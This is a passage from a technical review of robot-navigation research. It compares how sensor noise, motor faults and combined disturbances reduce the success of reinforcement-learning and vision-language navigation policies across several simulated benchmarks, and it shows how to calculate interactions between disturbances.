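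After n steps the current has pushed the robot n · s · v₀, while the gusts partly cancel and typically add up to only about s · v₀ · √(n(1 + a)/(1 − a)). At the highest severity, s = 1.5, the current pushes the robot 9 m in a hundred steps and the gusts push it about 2.5 m. Pushes of the same size that were independent at each step would add up to 0.9 m.

### Noise zones in a maze

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) compares four reinforcement-learning algorithms by testing their trained policies in a simulated 10 × 10 m maze. TD3 and PPO learn actions from rewards without modelling the world, PPO-LSTM adds a memory to PPO, and DreamerV3 also learns to predict what will happen next.

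Some policies received 20 lidar distances plus the exact distance and direction to a randomly placed goal. Others received only a camera image. For the camera tests, the researchers fixed the goal at the centre of the maze, because only DreamerV3 had learned to find a random goal from images within 500,000 training steps.

Each episode had a square zone somewhere in the maze where either Gaussian noise of up to 5 m corrupted the lidar readings or the camera image went black. The zones were 3, 5 or 7 m wide, and the largest covered up to 49% of the floor. The experiments varied severity by changing the zone's size and kept the noise strength fixed, so they don't show how accurate a lidar has to be.

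Policies trained without noise lost much of their performance. With lidar, TD3 fell from 87.2% success in a clean maze to 51.4% with a 7 m zone, and PPO fell from 83.0% to 35.2%. With a camera, DreamerV3 fell from 90.8% to 73.2% with a 3 m zone, and TD3 from 88.8% to 68.4%.

The researchers then trained new policies in mazes with 3 m zones. This raised the success rate of DreamerV3 with a camera from 73.2% to 80.6% in such mazes, but lowered it from 90.8% to 86.4% in clean ones. The success rate of PPO with lidar rose to 54.0% in mazes with a 7 m zone and fell to 68.0% in clean mazes. TD3 with lidar did worse everywhere.

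The success rates conceal a change in how PPO failed. Plots of 100 runs per condition show it:

| PPO trained with | Tested with | Reached goal | Crashed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | no noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| no noise | 7 m zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 m zones | no noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 m zones | 7 m zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The policy trained without noise tended to stop inside the zone until its 50 steps ran out, while the policy trained with noise kept driving. As a result, the noise-trained policy had no timeouts in the 7 m test, with 23 more successes and 27 more crashes than the other policy.

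The reward makes this gamble worthwhile. Arrival earns 1, a collision costs 1, and every other step costs 1/50, so a robot that waits out a whole episode loses as much as one that crashes immediately. Suppose a robot enters the zone with m steps left and has a chance p of reaching the goal if it drives on blindly. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the steps it takes, driving on is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth −m/50. Driving on is better whenever

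p > ½(1 − m/50).

With 30 steps left, a 20% chance of success is enough to justify risking a collision. If the collision penalty were 5, the chance would have to be 73%. The riskier behaviour therefore seems to come from combining noisy training with this reward, and a higher collision penalty might prevent it. Wisniewski and colleagues consider the behaviour unacceptable where safety matters.

The researchers suggest that the other policy stopped because the noisy readings were unlike any it had received in training. It had been trained without noise, so its stopping was probably not learned caution.

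One test used no obstacles and placed a 3 m dark zone around the goal. PPO trained on clean images reached the goal in 5 of 100 runs and usually stopped once the camera went black. PPO trained with dark zones reached it in 75, but this showed persistence rather than skill, because the policy drove in circles until it happened to hit the goal. In a furnished room, the same circling would risk a collision.

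### Corrupted images and depth readings

Wisniewski and colleagues used one kind of fault per sensor. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) used eight kinds for colour images and four for depth. The image corruptions are motion blur, low light without noise, low light with noise, spatter on the lens, flare, defocus, an object blocking the lens, and lost frames. The depth corruptions are Gaussian noise, missing data, false echoes from reflections ("multipath"), and coarse rounding. The benchmark also corrupts written instructions.

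Of the seven methods tested, ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written directions, while WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM search for objects. Many of them rely on large pre-trained vision or language models, and several need no training for navigation, so the results don't directly measure how well reinforcement-learning policies perform.

To compare methods with different clean scores, Jiang and colleagues report the share of performance that survives, averaged over K corruptions:

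retention = (1/K) Σₖ (success under corruption k)/(clean success).

VLFM came first under image corruptions, with a retention of 0.94. NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which use only colour images, kept 0.62 and 0.64 on one set of directions. Depth corruptions produced a different order:

| Method | Clean success | Gaussian depth noise | Multipath |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
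| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

The method least affected by bad images never succeeded with noisy depth. Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to distorted maps, in which false obstacles may block the robot's way. WMNav uses depth mainly to locate objects and makes its decisions from colour images, which may explain why its performance dropped less.

Averaging results across corruptions can hide a severe failure under one of them. L3MVN scored 2%, 25%, 34% and 51% under the four depth corruptions, which gives a retention of 0.56. A method that lost a little under half of its successes under every corruption would have the same retention. The main comparison also uses a single severity for each dataset, 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show the severity at which each method starts to fail.

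Jiang and colleagues tested four remedies. They applied the three for sensor faults to ETPNav, which kept 0.62 of its performance under depth corruption before treatment:

| Remedy | Retention, images | Retention, depth |
|---|---|---|
| Training on corrupted data, new corruption each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Training on corrupted data, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same with stronger corruption | 0.94 | 0.75 |
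| Distillation: a robust "teacher" network guides a "student" | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters: small correcting layers added to a frozen network | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The adapters were best for depth but failed for images, where success under individual corruptions ranged from 14% to 30%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the image network. The fourth remedy, a language model that rewrites instructions before the robot receives them, raised retention under corrupted instructions by 0.14 to 0.32.

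These gains may be smaller for a robot with a new fault, because training and testing used the same families of corruption. A small trial on a real robot showed the same pattern as the simulations. ETPNav needed 25 steps to reach its goal with clean images, 52 with lost frames, and 46 after training on corrupted data.

The benchmark leaves out actuator error by design. It represents vibration and wheel slip only as image effects, such as motion blur, so the robot still moves exactly as commanded.

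### What "matched levels" of noise can mean

Comparing a sensor fault with a motor fault requires a common scale, and Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) used percentages in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*. Their simulated robot navigates around obstacles using 64 lidar readings. For sensor noise, they added an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each reading. For actuator error, they replaced the chosen action with a random one with probability p. They set both σ and p to 2.5%, 5% and 7.5%, and found that actuator error did more damage "at matched levels". At 7.5%, the policies barely improved during training with either kind of error.

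The policies learned by self-imitation, without a reward function. The robot relabels its past runs in hindsight and imitates them. The new method also learns from failures to reach the original goal, and it performed better under mild and moderate sensor noise than two earlier self-imitation methods.

The noise was present in both training and testing, so the experiment shows whether a robot can learn to navigate under noise but not how well an already trained policy tolerates it. A policy might fail because noise degraded its training data or because noise disrupts its choices while driving. Separating the two causes would require testing policies trained without noise in noisy conditions, and vice versa, as the maze experiments did.

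The word "matched" is also doubtful, because the two amounts are equal only in that both can be written as "5%". A σ of 5% is a distance on the lidar's scale, and every reading has some error at every step. A p of 5% is the frequency of faulty actions, so about 95 actions in 100 are carried out perfectly and the others may send the robot in any direction.

Even the effect of sensor noise alone depends on how an algorithm uses the readings. If a policy effectively averages all 64 readings, a 5% error per reading shrinks to 5%/√64, or about 0.6%. If an algorithm instead measures the distance between two whole scans, the errors add up to roughly 5% × √64 = 40% of the scale. Errors added up this way in one of the older methods, which counts a goal as reached when the current scan lies within 0.1 of the goal scan. The mildest noise, 2.5%, typically shifts a scan by 0.2. The share of examples counted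 as successes fell from about 64% to 3%.

The ranking of sensor and actuator faults depends on the chosen scale. This dependence may be why these results disagree with the 2022 disturbance-injection study, in which learned controllers tolerated disturbed actions better than disturbed observations. Different tasks and training methods could also explain the disagreement.

Two policies can receive different disturbances at the same nominal level. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), the robot sometimes samples its action from the policy's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. A policy that gives one action a probability of 99% will rarely deviate from it, whereas a policy that spreads probability more evenly will deviate often. When actions were sampled at 40% of steps, the new method lost 0.96 points of SPL and the baseline lost 4.07.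 Some of that gap could arise because the new method deviated less often, rather than because it recovered better.

Two other ways of matching severities are easier to defend. One sets both severities from measurements of the same robot, such as its lidar error and wheel slip. The other increases each disturbance until the success rate halves, then reports that severity in physical units. If 7 cm of drift per step halves the success rate, for example, an engineer can compare that figure with the drift of a real robot.

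### Pushing a robot away from the person it follows

*Knocked Off Course* measures motion faults in physical units. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that produce motion commands from camera video and a written description. The models had to follow a described person through a building. The 2,102 episodes come from three collections of simulated buildings: 721 in Matterport3D, 684 in HM3D and 697 in HSSD.

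An episode lasts at most 300 steps. It ends early if the robot comes within 0.5 m of the person or stays too far away for too long. An episode that reaches the step limit counts as a success if, at that moment, the robot can see the person and is within 3 m.

The disturbances move the robot after each commanded step, and the camera shows the result. Besides the current and the gust, there are two that rotate it:

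- **Veer** turns the robot slightly to the same side whenever it drives, as a worn wheel would.
- **Target loss** turns the robot until the person is 10° to 30° outside the camera's view, either in one step ("instant") or over several ("smooth").

For current, gust and veer, the severities are 16%, 24%, 32% and 48% of a reference step of 18.7 cm or 9°. For comparison, the researchers cite wheel slip of about 20% for a rover on gentle sandy slopes. At the highest severity, the share of clean successes that each model lost was:

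| Disturbance | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 66% | 47% | 59% |
| Veer | 54% | 7% | 80% |
| Gust | 36% | 19% | 33% |
| Instant target loss | 81% | 91% | 95% |
| Smooth target loss | 69% | 44% | 90% |
| *Clean success rate* | *61.6%* | *91.5%* | *78.0%* |

The target-loss rows count only episodes in which the rotation took place. The rotation could happen only while the robot was tracking the person, and it did not occur in about a fifth of the episodes with Uni-NaVid, the weakest tracker.

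A policy's performance under one disturbance does not predict its performance under the others. Uni-NaVid's success rate fell the most under the current, while OmTrackVLA's fell the most under veer. Their ranking by success rate also changed. OmTrackVLA succeeded in about 32% of episodes under the current and about 16% under veer, compared with 21% and 28% for Uni-NaVid. LightNav-0 had the highest success rate under every disturbance except instant target loss, where Uni-NaVid overtook it.

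Part of this comes from exposure, because veer acts only while the robot drives forward or sideways. Those steps made up 57% of Uni-NaVid's total, 80% of LightNav-0's and 96% of OmTrackVLA's, so OmTrackVLA was exposed to the most veer. But exposure can't explain why LightNav-0 lost far less than Uni-NaVid, since LightNav-0 was exposed to more veer.

LightNav-0 appears to correct a slow rotation while it can still see the person. After the mildest smooth rotation in the Matterport3D buildings, it had lost track of the person in 44% of cases, compared with 71% for Uni-NaVid and 79% for OmTrackVLA. LightNav-0 processes its two latest images together, while the other models heavily compress earlier images and so lose most of the evidence of small movements. Zlotnikov and colleagues leave open whether this difference explains why LightNav-0 lost the person less often.

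An instant rotation removes the visual cue that LightNav-0 depends on. The robot then has to infer from the shifted scene which way it was rotated, then turn back. All three models did so only slightly more often than chance. A simple classifier could read the direction of the rotation from the networks' internal states, but that signal had almost no influence on the next turn, which mostly followed the visible person. When a scripted controller received the true direction, it found the person again significantly more often with the same movements available to the models.

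### Why a steady push does more damage than gusts

At the two highest severities, every model succeeded less often under the current than under the gusts in every set of buildings, even though both moved the robot equally far per step. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the current's persistence, not the size of the displacement.

The accumulation explains much of this. In the Matterport3D episodes at the highest severity, the current's pushes added up to a median of 6.7 m, compared with 1.9 m for the gusts. The current also acts continuously, so a robot driving straight against it loses 9 cm of each 18.7 cm step and needs about twice as many steps to cover the same distance. A push from the side is especially hard for Uni-NaVid to correct because it has no command for moving sideways and must turn to compensate, while LightNav-0 can step sideways.

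A steady current does more damage than gusts when the two are matched per step, because it carries the robot further. The result reverses when they are matched by total displacement. The mildest current is a third as strong as the strongest current, so over runs of similar length its pushes add up to about 2.2 m, close to the total for the strongest gusts. In this comparison, the gusts do more damage in all nine combinations of model and buildings. For example, OmTrackVLA in Matterport3D succeeded in 69.8% of episodes with the mildest current and 48.1% with the strongest gusts. For the same total displacement, larger and less predictable pushes seem harder to handle.

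The half-success measure doesn't require choosing between these two ways of matching. By interpolation, OmTrackVLA in Matterport3D loses half its successes at just under 3° of veer per driving step or about 7 cm of current per step. It loses fewer than half under gusts of 9 cm, the strongest tested.

### What carries over to policies trained by reinforcement learning

The percentages in *Knocked Off Course* describe three VLAs that follow people, so they don't apply to a reinforcement-learning policy that drives to a fixed goal. The experimental design can still be reused. Any policy can be tested with the same seeded pushes in paired episodes, with severity stated in centimetres and degrees. The calculation of how error accumulates also holds for any robot, although policies will differ in how well they correct the error.

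A push probably matters less if the robot still has information about where its goal is. The lidar policies in the maze received the exact distance and direction to the goal at every step, even inside a noise zone. A push would leave that information intact, much as a slow rotation leaves the person in view. A policy that must find its goal in a camera image is more vulnerable, because a sudden turn can move the goal out of view. None of these experiments tested that prediction on reinforcement-learning policies.

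Reinforcement learning may help a policy cope with motion errors. During training, the robot drives off course through its own mistakes and has to recover, whereas a policy trained to imitate good driving sees few such situations. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated cars, with random errors added to the acceleration and steering commands of several driving planners. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, lost at most 8% of its overall score even at the highest severity, while planners trained by imitation drifted persistently under slowly changing errors. CaRL was the only reinforcement-learning planner in the comparison, so other features of its design could explain the result.

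Canevaro and colleagues use the same three values of σ for errors drawn anew at each step and for errors that change slowly. The slow errors follow dx = −θx dt + σ dW with θ = 2 per second, so their standard deviation settles at σ/√(2θ), which is σ/2. The slow errors are therefore half as large as the others at the same σ, and any extra damage they cause comes despite their smaller size.

Sensor faults may remain the larger problem for reinforcement-learning policies. In *NavRL++* (2026), perception failure lowered success more than any other single disturbance, by over 5% at every obstacle density.

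Training a policy against one disturbance doesn't guarantee that it will handle another. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained Uni-NaVid further on episodes with random rotations. Compared from the same moment of target loss, its success rose by 5 to 8 points after instant rotations and by 12 to 22 after smooth ones. Success also rose under gusts, although the new training data contained none. Under the steady current, no version of the training produced a significant overall gain.

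## Experiments that combine disturbances

A robot with a worn wheel usually has an imperfect sensor as well. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots with motorised joints, where wear, warming up or a heavy load changes several motion errors at once. Tests of single disturbances predict their combined effect only if the disturbances act independently, and researchers can check that only by applying them together.

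### Factorial tests and how fast they grow

A factorial test runs every level of one disturbance with every level of another. Suppose sensor noise and actuator error can each be absent, small, medium or large. The test then has 4 × 4 = 16 cells. One cell has no disturbance, six have one, and nine have both. At 1,000 episodes per cell, the test takes 16,000 episodes.

Each new disturbance multiplies the number of cells. Ten faults that are either on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) presents a navigation benchmark with seven image corruptions, five of them with five severities, and four motion faults. Counting the clean settings, that makes 28 image conditions and 5 motion conditions, or 140 cells. At 1,100 episodes per cell and up to 300 steps per episode, a full test of one policy could take 46 million steps. Training a separate policy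 for every cell and testing each one in all the cells, to see which training helps where, would square the number of cells.

Most researchers therefore run only part of the grid. Some combine disturbances at matching levels, such as medium noise with medium actuator error, and others switch on every fault at once. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* uses seven scenarios that mix four motion errors in different proportions, each meant to resemble a plausible robot condition. These tests measure how well a policy copes with the chosen combinations, but they can miss a damaging pair.

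Researchers also need to state the order in which a combined test applies its disturbances. If one fault scales a range reading up by 10% and another adds 0.5 m, a wall 1 m away appears at 1.60 m when the scaling comes first and 1.65 m when the addition comes first. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for such tests, applies disturbances in an explicit order and gives each its own seeded random numbers. Adding motor noise then does not have to change the random draws for the sensor noise, so researchers can still compare cells episode by episode.

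### How to measure an interaction

Two disturbances interact if their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict. Let S₀ be the clean success rate, S_A and S_B the rates under each disturbance alone, and S_AB the rate under both. If disturbance A preserves a share S_A/S₀ of successes and B independently preserves a share S_B/S₀, then

expected S_AB = S₀ · (S_A/S₀) · (S_B/S₀) = S_A · S_B/S₀,

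interaction = observed S_AB − expected S_AB.

A negative interaction means that the combination does more damage than the separate tests predict.

*TRIAGE* (2026) uses a full two-by-two design, although its task is lifting a cube with a simulated robot arm, not navigation. One method succeeded in 96.8% of clean episodes, 80.6% with sensor noise, 70.1% with a changed object mass or friction, and 59.4% with both disturbances. If each disturbance reduced success by the same proportion with or without the other, the combined rate would be 80.6 × 70.1/96.8 = 58.4%, which is 1.0 point below the observed rate. With 1,000 independent episodes per condition, the standard error of this difference is about 2.2 points, so there is no clear evidence of an interaction.

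The result depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. Adding the two losses, 16.2 and 26.7 points, predicts a success rate of 53.9%, so the observed 59.4% looks surprisingly good. Multiplying is usually better for success rates because a second fault can cause failure only in episodes that would have succeeded with the first.

Even the multiplication rule can be wrong when episodes differ in difficulty. Suppose neither fault affects the easy half of the episodes, and each fault independently causes failure in 50% of the hard half. The success rate is 75% with either fault alone, so the rule gives 56.3% for both together. The actual rate is 62.5%, because both faults cause failures only in the hard episodes, so their failures overlap more often than the rule assumes. Calculating the interaction separately for easy and hard episodes would remove this error.

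### Position error and motor error in an office

In *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020) report an early experiment of this kind. They scanned an office of about 150 m² and tested a reinforcement-learning policy in the virtual copy. The policy received a colour image and the goal's position relative to the robot. At each step, it could move the robot forward 25 cm, turn it 10° left or right, or stop. An episode counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps. All policies were tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

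The sensor noise affected the robot's estimate of its own position, not its images. The position errors had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m, with heading errors of 7°, 15° and 30°. Actuator error had standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 cm for driving and 5°, 10° and 20° for turning. The researchers measured the medium actuator error on a real robot and based the medium position error on a typical image-based localisation system. This makes it more reasonable to call the two medium levels "matched" than if they had been set at equal percentages.

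The first four result columns below are for a policy trained without noise, which succeeded in 99.1% of clean episodes. The expected rates come from applying the multiplication rule to its single-disturbance results.

| Level | Position error alone | Actuator error alone | Both, expected | Both, observed | Both, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.1% | 98.9% | 88.9% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
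| Medium | 56.6% | 97.0% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Large | 18.7% | 88.6% | 16.7% | 16.2% | 27.9% |

Position error caused most of the performance loss. The largest interaction, −4.4 points at the medium level, is about twice its standard error if the samples are treated as independent, so it is weak evidence that position and actuator errors worsen each other's effects. The experiment covered only ten of the sixteen combinations and never paired, for example, a small position error with a large actuator error.

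*Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* supports the same ranking by removing one source of error from a noisy setting instead of adding one. A robot with noisy images and motors still succeeded in 99.8% of episodes when it had an exact position sensor.

Training with the same noise used in testing helped much more when only one kind was present. At the medium level, training with position error raised success under that error from 56.6% to 79.1%, whereas training with both position and motor error raised success under both by only 1.9 points. One possible reason is that the network has a memory and receives its previous action as an input. It can therefore learn to track its moves and discount a false position reading when the motors are accurate, but motor error makes this tracking unreliable.

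The failure locations fit this explanation. After training on medium position error or medium actuator error alone, most remaining failures ended close to the goal. Training on both left the distribution of final distances almost unchanged.

Rosano and colleagues then replaced the virtual images with real photographs of the office. Training with noise mostly made the policy worse. When small position and actuator errors were combined, the policy fine-tuned without noise succeeded in 78.8% of episodes and the one fine-tuned with noise in 62.7%. When both errors were large, the success rates were 18.7% and 11.8%. The noise-trained policy had to adapt to both the photographs and the noise within the same 1.2 million training frames, which may have been too few.

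### Image corruptions and motion faults in apartments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied a much wider range of faults in 15 simulated apartments that they had not used to train their policies. The robot had to drive to a coordinate in 1,100 episodes and find a named object in 1,095. It succeeded if it chose to stop within 300 steps and was no more than 20 cm from the coordinate, or no more than 1 m from the object with the object in view.

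The seven image corruptions were low light, motion blur, defocus, speckle noise, spatter on the lens, a cracked lens and a narrower field of view. The four motion faults were:

- **Constant bias:** each move or turn is too long or too short by an amount fixed for the episode.
- **Random motion error:** the length of each 25 cm move varies with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each 30° turn with one of 10°.
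- **Drift:** forward moves veer about 10° to one side.
- **Motor failure:** either left turns or right turns stop working for the whole episode.

The researchers trained the policies by reinforcement learning with clean images and very small motion errors. They gave the robot that navigated to coordinates an exact position sensor, and tested versions with and without an accurate depth camera. For corruptions with several severity levels, the table shows success at the highest level.

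| Disturbance | Coordinate goal, colour | Coordinate goal, colour and depth | Object search, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% |
| Defocus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Narrow view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% |
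| Constant bias | 92.8% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| Random motion error | 94.7% | 96.7% | 30.9% |
| Drift | 95.7% | 93.4% | 29.7% |
| Motor failure | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% |

When the goal was a coordinate, clean depth input prevented almost all the loss of performance from most image corruptions, but it did not help with motor failure. Corrupted images reduced performance far more in object search, presumably because the robot needs the images to recognise the object as well as to avoid obstacles.

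The main experiment also combined three image corruptions with two motion faults. For the colour-only robot with a coordinate goal, results for all six combinations were within 4 points of the multiplication rule's prediction. The largest gap in the three-run averages was 2.5 points. Bad images and inaccurate moves therefore did not noticeably worsen each other's effects.

The supplement to *ROBUSTNAV* contains combinations that behave very differently. The calculations below use its results and the single-disturbance results, all for coordinate goals.

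| Robot and combined disturbances | Each alone | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: speckle noise + drift | 67.4%, 95.7% | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| Colour: defocus + random motion error | 75.9%, 94.7% | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| Colour: cracked lens + low light | 82.1%, 94.4% | 78.4% | 70.2% |
| Colour: cracked lens + motion blur | 82.1%, 95.7% | 79.5% | 26.0% |
| Colour and depth: low light + noisy depth | 99.5%, 85.3% | 86.0% | 77.9% |
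| Colour and depth: speckle noise + noisy depth | 98.7%, 85.3% | 85.4% | 75.1% |

The robot tolerated a cracked lens or motion blur alone, but the two together reduced its successes by about three-quarters. The order in which the two effects are applied may matter. Blur applied after the crack smears the crack, whereas a real crack moves with the camera and would stay sharp.

The depth results are a stronger argument for combined tests. With clean depth, speckle noise had no measurable effect, so someone testing each disturbance alone would conclude that the robot was immune to it. When the depth readings were also noisy, speckle noise lowered success from 85.3% to 75.1%. The robot had probably been relying on depth whenever its colour images were poor.

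These results suggest that two faults are most likely to interact when they damage alternative sources of the same information, such as colour and depth, which can both reveal nearby obstacles. This can help in choosing which cells to run. Motion errors left the exact position sensor intact, and a robot without that sensor might show a larger interaction.

### Collisions and stopping

Success rates hide some of the effect of combining faults. The supplement to *ROBUSTNAV* also counts failed actions, which occur when the robot drives into something:

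| Disturbance | Coordinate goal, colour | Object search, colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 per episode | 4.0 per episode |
| Defocus | 14.6 | 8.5 |
| Drift | 11.8 | 13.2 |
| Defocus + drift | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Drift barely changed the robot's success at reaching coordinates, but it more than quadrupled the number of collisions. Adding defocus increased collisions further. During object search, however, drift and defocus together caused fewer collisions than drift alone, perhaps because the robot stopped early or spent more time turning.

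In the coordinate task, the robot almost never stopped in the wrong place. Collisions did not end an episode, so nearly all failures must have been timeouts. Under defocus, for example, about 24% of episodes failed, but fewer than 1% could have ended with the robot stopping in the wrong place.

In object search, agents also often stopped out of range of the target. This was true of 62% of stops in clean episodes, 61% with drift, 79% with defocus and 80% with both. Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculated the oracle success rate, which doesn't require a stop. In clean episodes it was 38.2%, 7.1 points above the ordinary rate. With defocus and drift it fell to about 18.5%, 13.9 points above the ordinary rate of 4.6%. Bad images therefore impaired both the search and the decision to stop.

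### How a broken turn becomes a timeout

When a motor fails, a step budget can change the apparent cause of a failed run. The robot turns in steps of 30°. If right turns stop working, it can still face 30° to the right by turning left eleven times, through 330°. A 90° right turn takes nine left turns instead of three right ones.

If a robot follows a 6 m route that takes 24 forward moves and a stop, and also makes ten separate right turns, the episode lasts 35 steps with working motors and 135 with the fault. With 25 right turns, the episode lasts 300 steps with the fault. A 26th turn makes it time out, although the same route would take 51 steps without the fault.

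Smaller turns make this worse. In the office test by Rosano and colleagues, the robot turns 10° at a time, so replacing one right turn would take 35 left turns. Five such replacements would bring the 6 m route to 200 steps, the test's limit.

Such detours probably don't explain all the timeouts under motor failure. The longest routes to coordinate goals were 9.6 m, or about 39 forward moves, so a policy that switched to left turns could finish many of them within 300 steps. A policy trained with working motors may keep choosing the broken turn while the robot stands still. Both behaviours end in a timeout, but a higher step limit would help only the robot that makes detours. Logging the commanded and actual turns would distinguish the two behaviours.

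SPL, which ignores turning, can't. Among successful runs, average path efficiency was 0.86 with motor failure and 0.84 without it.

### Five faults in a crowded test area

*NavRL++*, a 2026 system for drones and walking robots, separates the faults that appear when a policy moves from simulation to a robot. Its policy learns by reinforcement learning and receives distances to fixed obstacles, estimates of moving obstacles, and the robot's own state. The developers first trained it without faults, then tested it among 300 to 400 fixed and 60 to 100 moving obstacles in a 40 × 40 m area. They introduced five faults:

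| Fault | How the test creates it | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | random errors in obstacle and robot estimates | about 1–3% |
| Perception failure | each detected moving obstacle disappears with probability 30% | more than 5% |
| Input delay | information arrives up to 0.1 s late | about 1–3% |
| Action delay | commands take effect up to 0.04 s late | about 1–3% |
| Control response | the strength of the speed controller varies by up to 40% | about 1–3% |
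| All five | | more than 10%; more than 15% in the densest setting |

During a 0.1 s delay, a drone flying at 2 m/s gets 35 cm closer to an obstacle approaching it at 1.5 m/s. Sensor noise caused the largest increase in abrupt speed changes, and all five faults together raised that measure to about 2.5 times its level without faults.

The developers describe the joint result as a compounded effect, but the faults may not have interacted. If perception failure reduces successes by 5% and each of the other four faults reduces them by 1% to 3%, the multiplication rule predicts a total loss of about 9% to 16%, which is compatible with the observed losses. Testing every combination of the five faults would take 32 conditions per obstacle density. The experiment tested seven, with no faults, each fault alone, and all five together, so it can't show whether a particular pair, such as delay and perception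 failure, is especially dangerous.

Slow control has a similar effect to delay. In a separate test of the finished policy, the success rate was 94.1% with 50 commands per second, 93.2% with 10, and 84.7% with 2.

### Fine-tuning on measured faults, and trials on robots

The developers then continued training with all five faults present, a step they call perturbation-aware fine-tuning. They based the fault ranges on measurements and on experience with their robots. For example, they set the input delay from measurements and chose the 30% miss rate as a cautious estimate of how often perception fails.

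They fine-tuned a convolutional network, which uses only the current observation, and a transformer, which also receives two seconds of history. Each result below comes from 10,000 trials with the faults present.

| Network | Fine-tuned on faults? | Densest setting, fixed obstacles | Densest setting, moving obstacles | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | no | 98.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
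| Convolutional | yes | 71.0% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| Transformer | no | 99.6% | 76.5% | 90.5% |
| Transformer | yes | 99.8% | 84.0% | 94.1% |

Fine-tuning helped the transformer among moving obstacles but made the convolutional policy much worse among fixed ones. Observation history may explain part of the difference. If each observation has an independent 30% chance of missing an obstacle, the chance that all five observations in the history miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Real detectors often miss the same hidden object several times in a row, so history may help less on a robot.

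It is still unclear why the fine-tuned convolutional policy did better with moving obstacles than without them. Separate counts of collisions and timeouts would help explain this, but the success rates combine the two. The comparison also limits how much improvement can be credited to fine-tuning, because the final system beat the convolutional policy without fine-tuning by only 1.2 points on average, although it moved much more smoothly.

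Since the test used the same five faults as the fine-tuning, the developers also ran the finished policy in a different simulator. In 100 trials per setting, it succeeded in at least 99% of runs with fixed obstacles and 81% to 94% of runs with moving ones, compared with 50% to 68% for the older NavRL policy with moving obstacles. These results are good evidence that the whole system transfers to another simulator, but they do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning because the comparison did not include the same transformer without fine-tuning.

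The robot trials used one policy on a drone and a four-legged robot, which avoided pedestrians, explored unknown areas and followed inspection routes. The developers describe these trials qualitatively and give no success rate. The robots had a safety shield that replaced dangerous commands, so the trials tested the policy and shield together. In dense crowds, the shield can fail to find a safe command and then hold the robot still. The policy itself may oscillate in gaps with less than 10 to 20 cm of clearance on each side.

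A robot trial would be more informative if it repeated the simulated faults both separately and together. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) uses this design for a boat that collects floating waste. The researchers ran the same goals and disturbance profiles in simulation and on the water. Two of the 14 conditions combine a weakened thruster, disturbed motion and noisy perception, at moderate and strong levels. The researchers also tested each disturbance separately at those levels.

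### Wrong positions and a map

Some experiments combine disturbances without testing each one separately. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya et al., 2024) tested two systems that search for objects named in words, with position and actuator noise in the same episodes. The actuator errors came from measurements of a similar robot, and the position errors were at most 7 mm and 2° at each step.

VLFM uses a map to choose where to explore. Its success rate fell from 35.2% to 28.8% on familiar object types and from 35.2% to 29.1% on unfamiliar ones. The other system, DAgRL+OD, explores with a policy trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and uses a separate detector to recognise the object. Its success rate fell by at most 0.3 points, although its SPL fell by up to 3.0 because the system needed longer paths. Neither system had trained with this noise.

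Yokoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to VLFM's map, which becomes inaccurate when the robot records objects from the wrong position. DAgRL+OD explores using recent images and needs its position only for the final approach to a detected object. The explanation is plausible, but without separate results for position and actuator noise, nobody can calculate how the two kinds of noise interact or tell which harmed VLFM more.

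Position error also depends on whether heading errors accumulate. If each step adds a new heading error of up to 2° to the previous ones, the typical heading error after 500 steps is about 26°, compared with at most 2° if each error replaces the last. A reproducible test should specify which applies.

### Should a policy train on the faults in its test?

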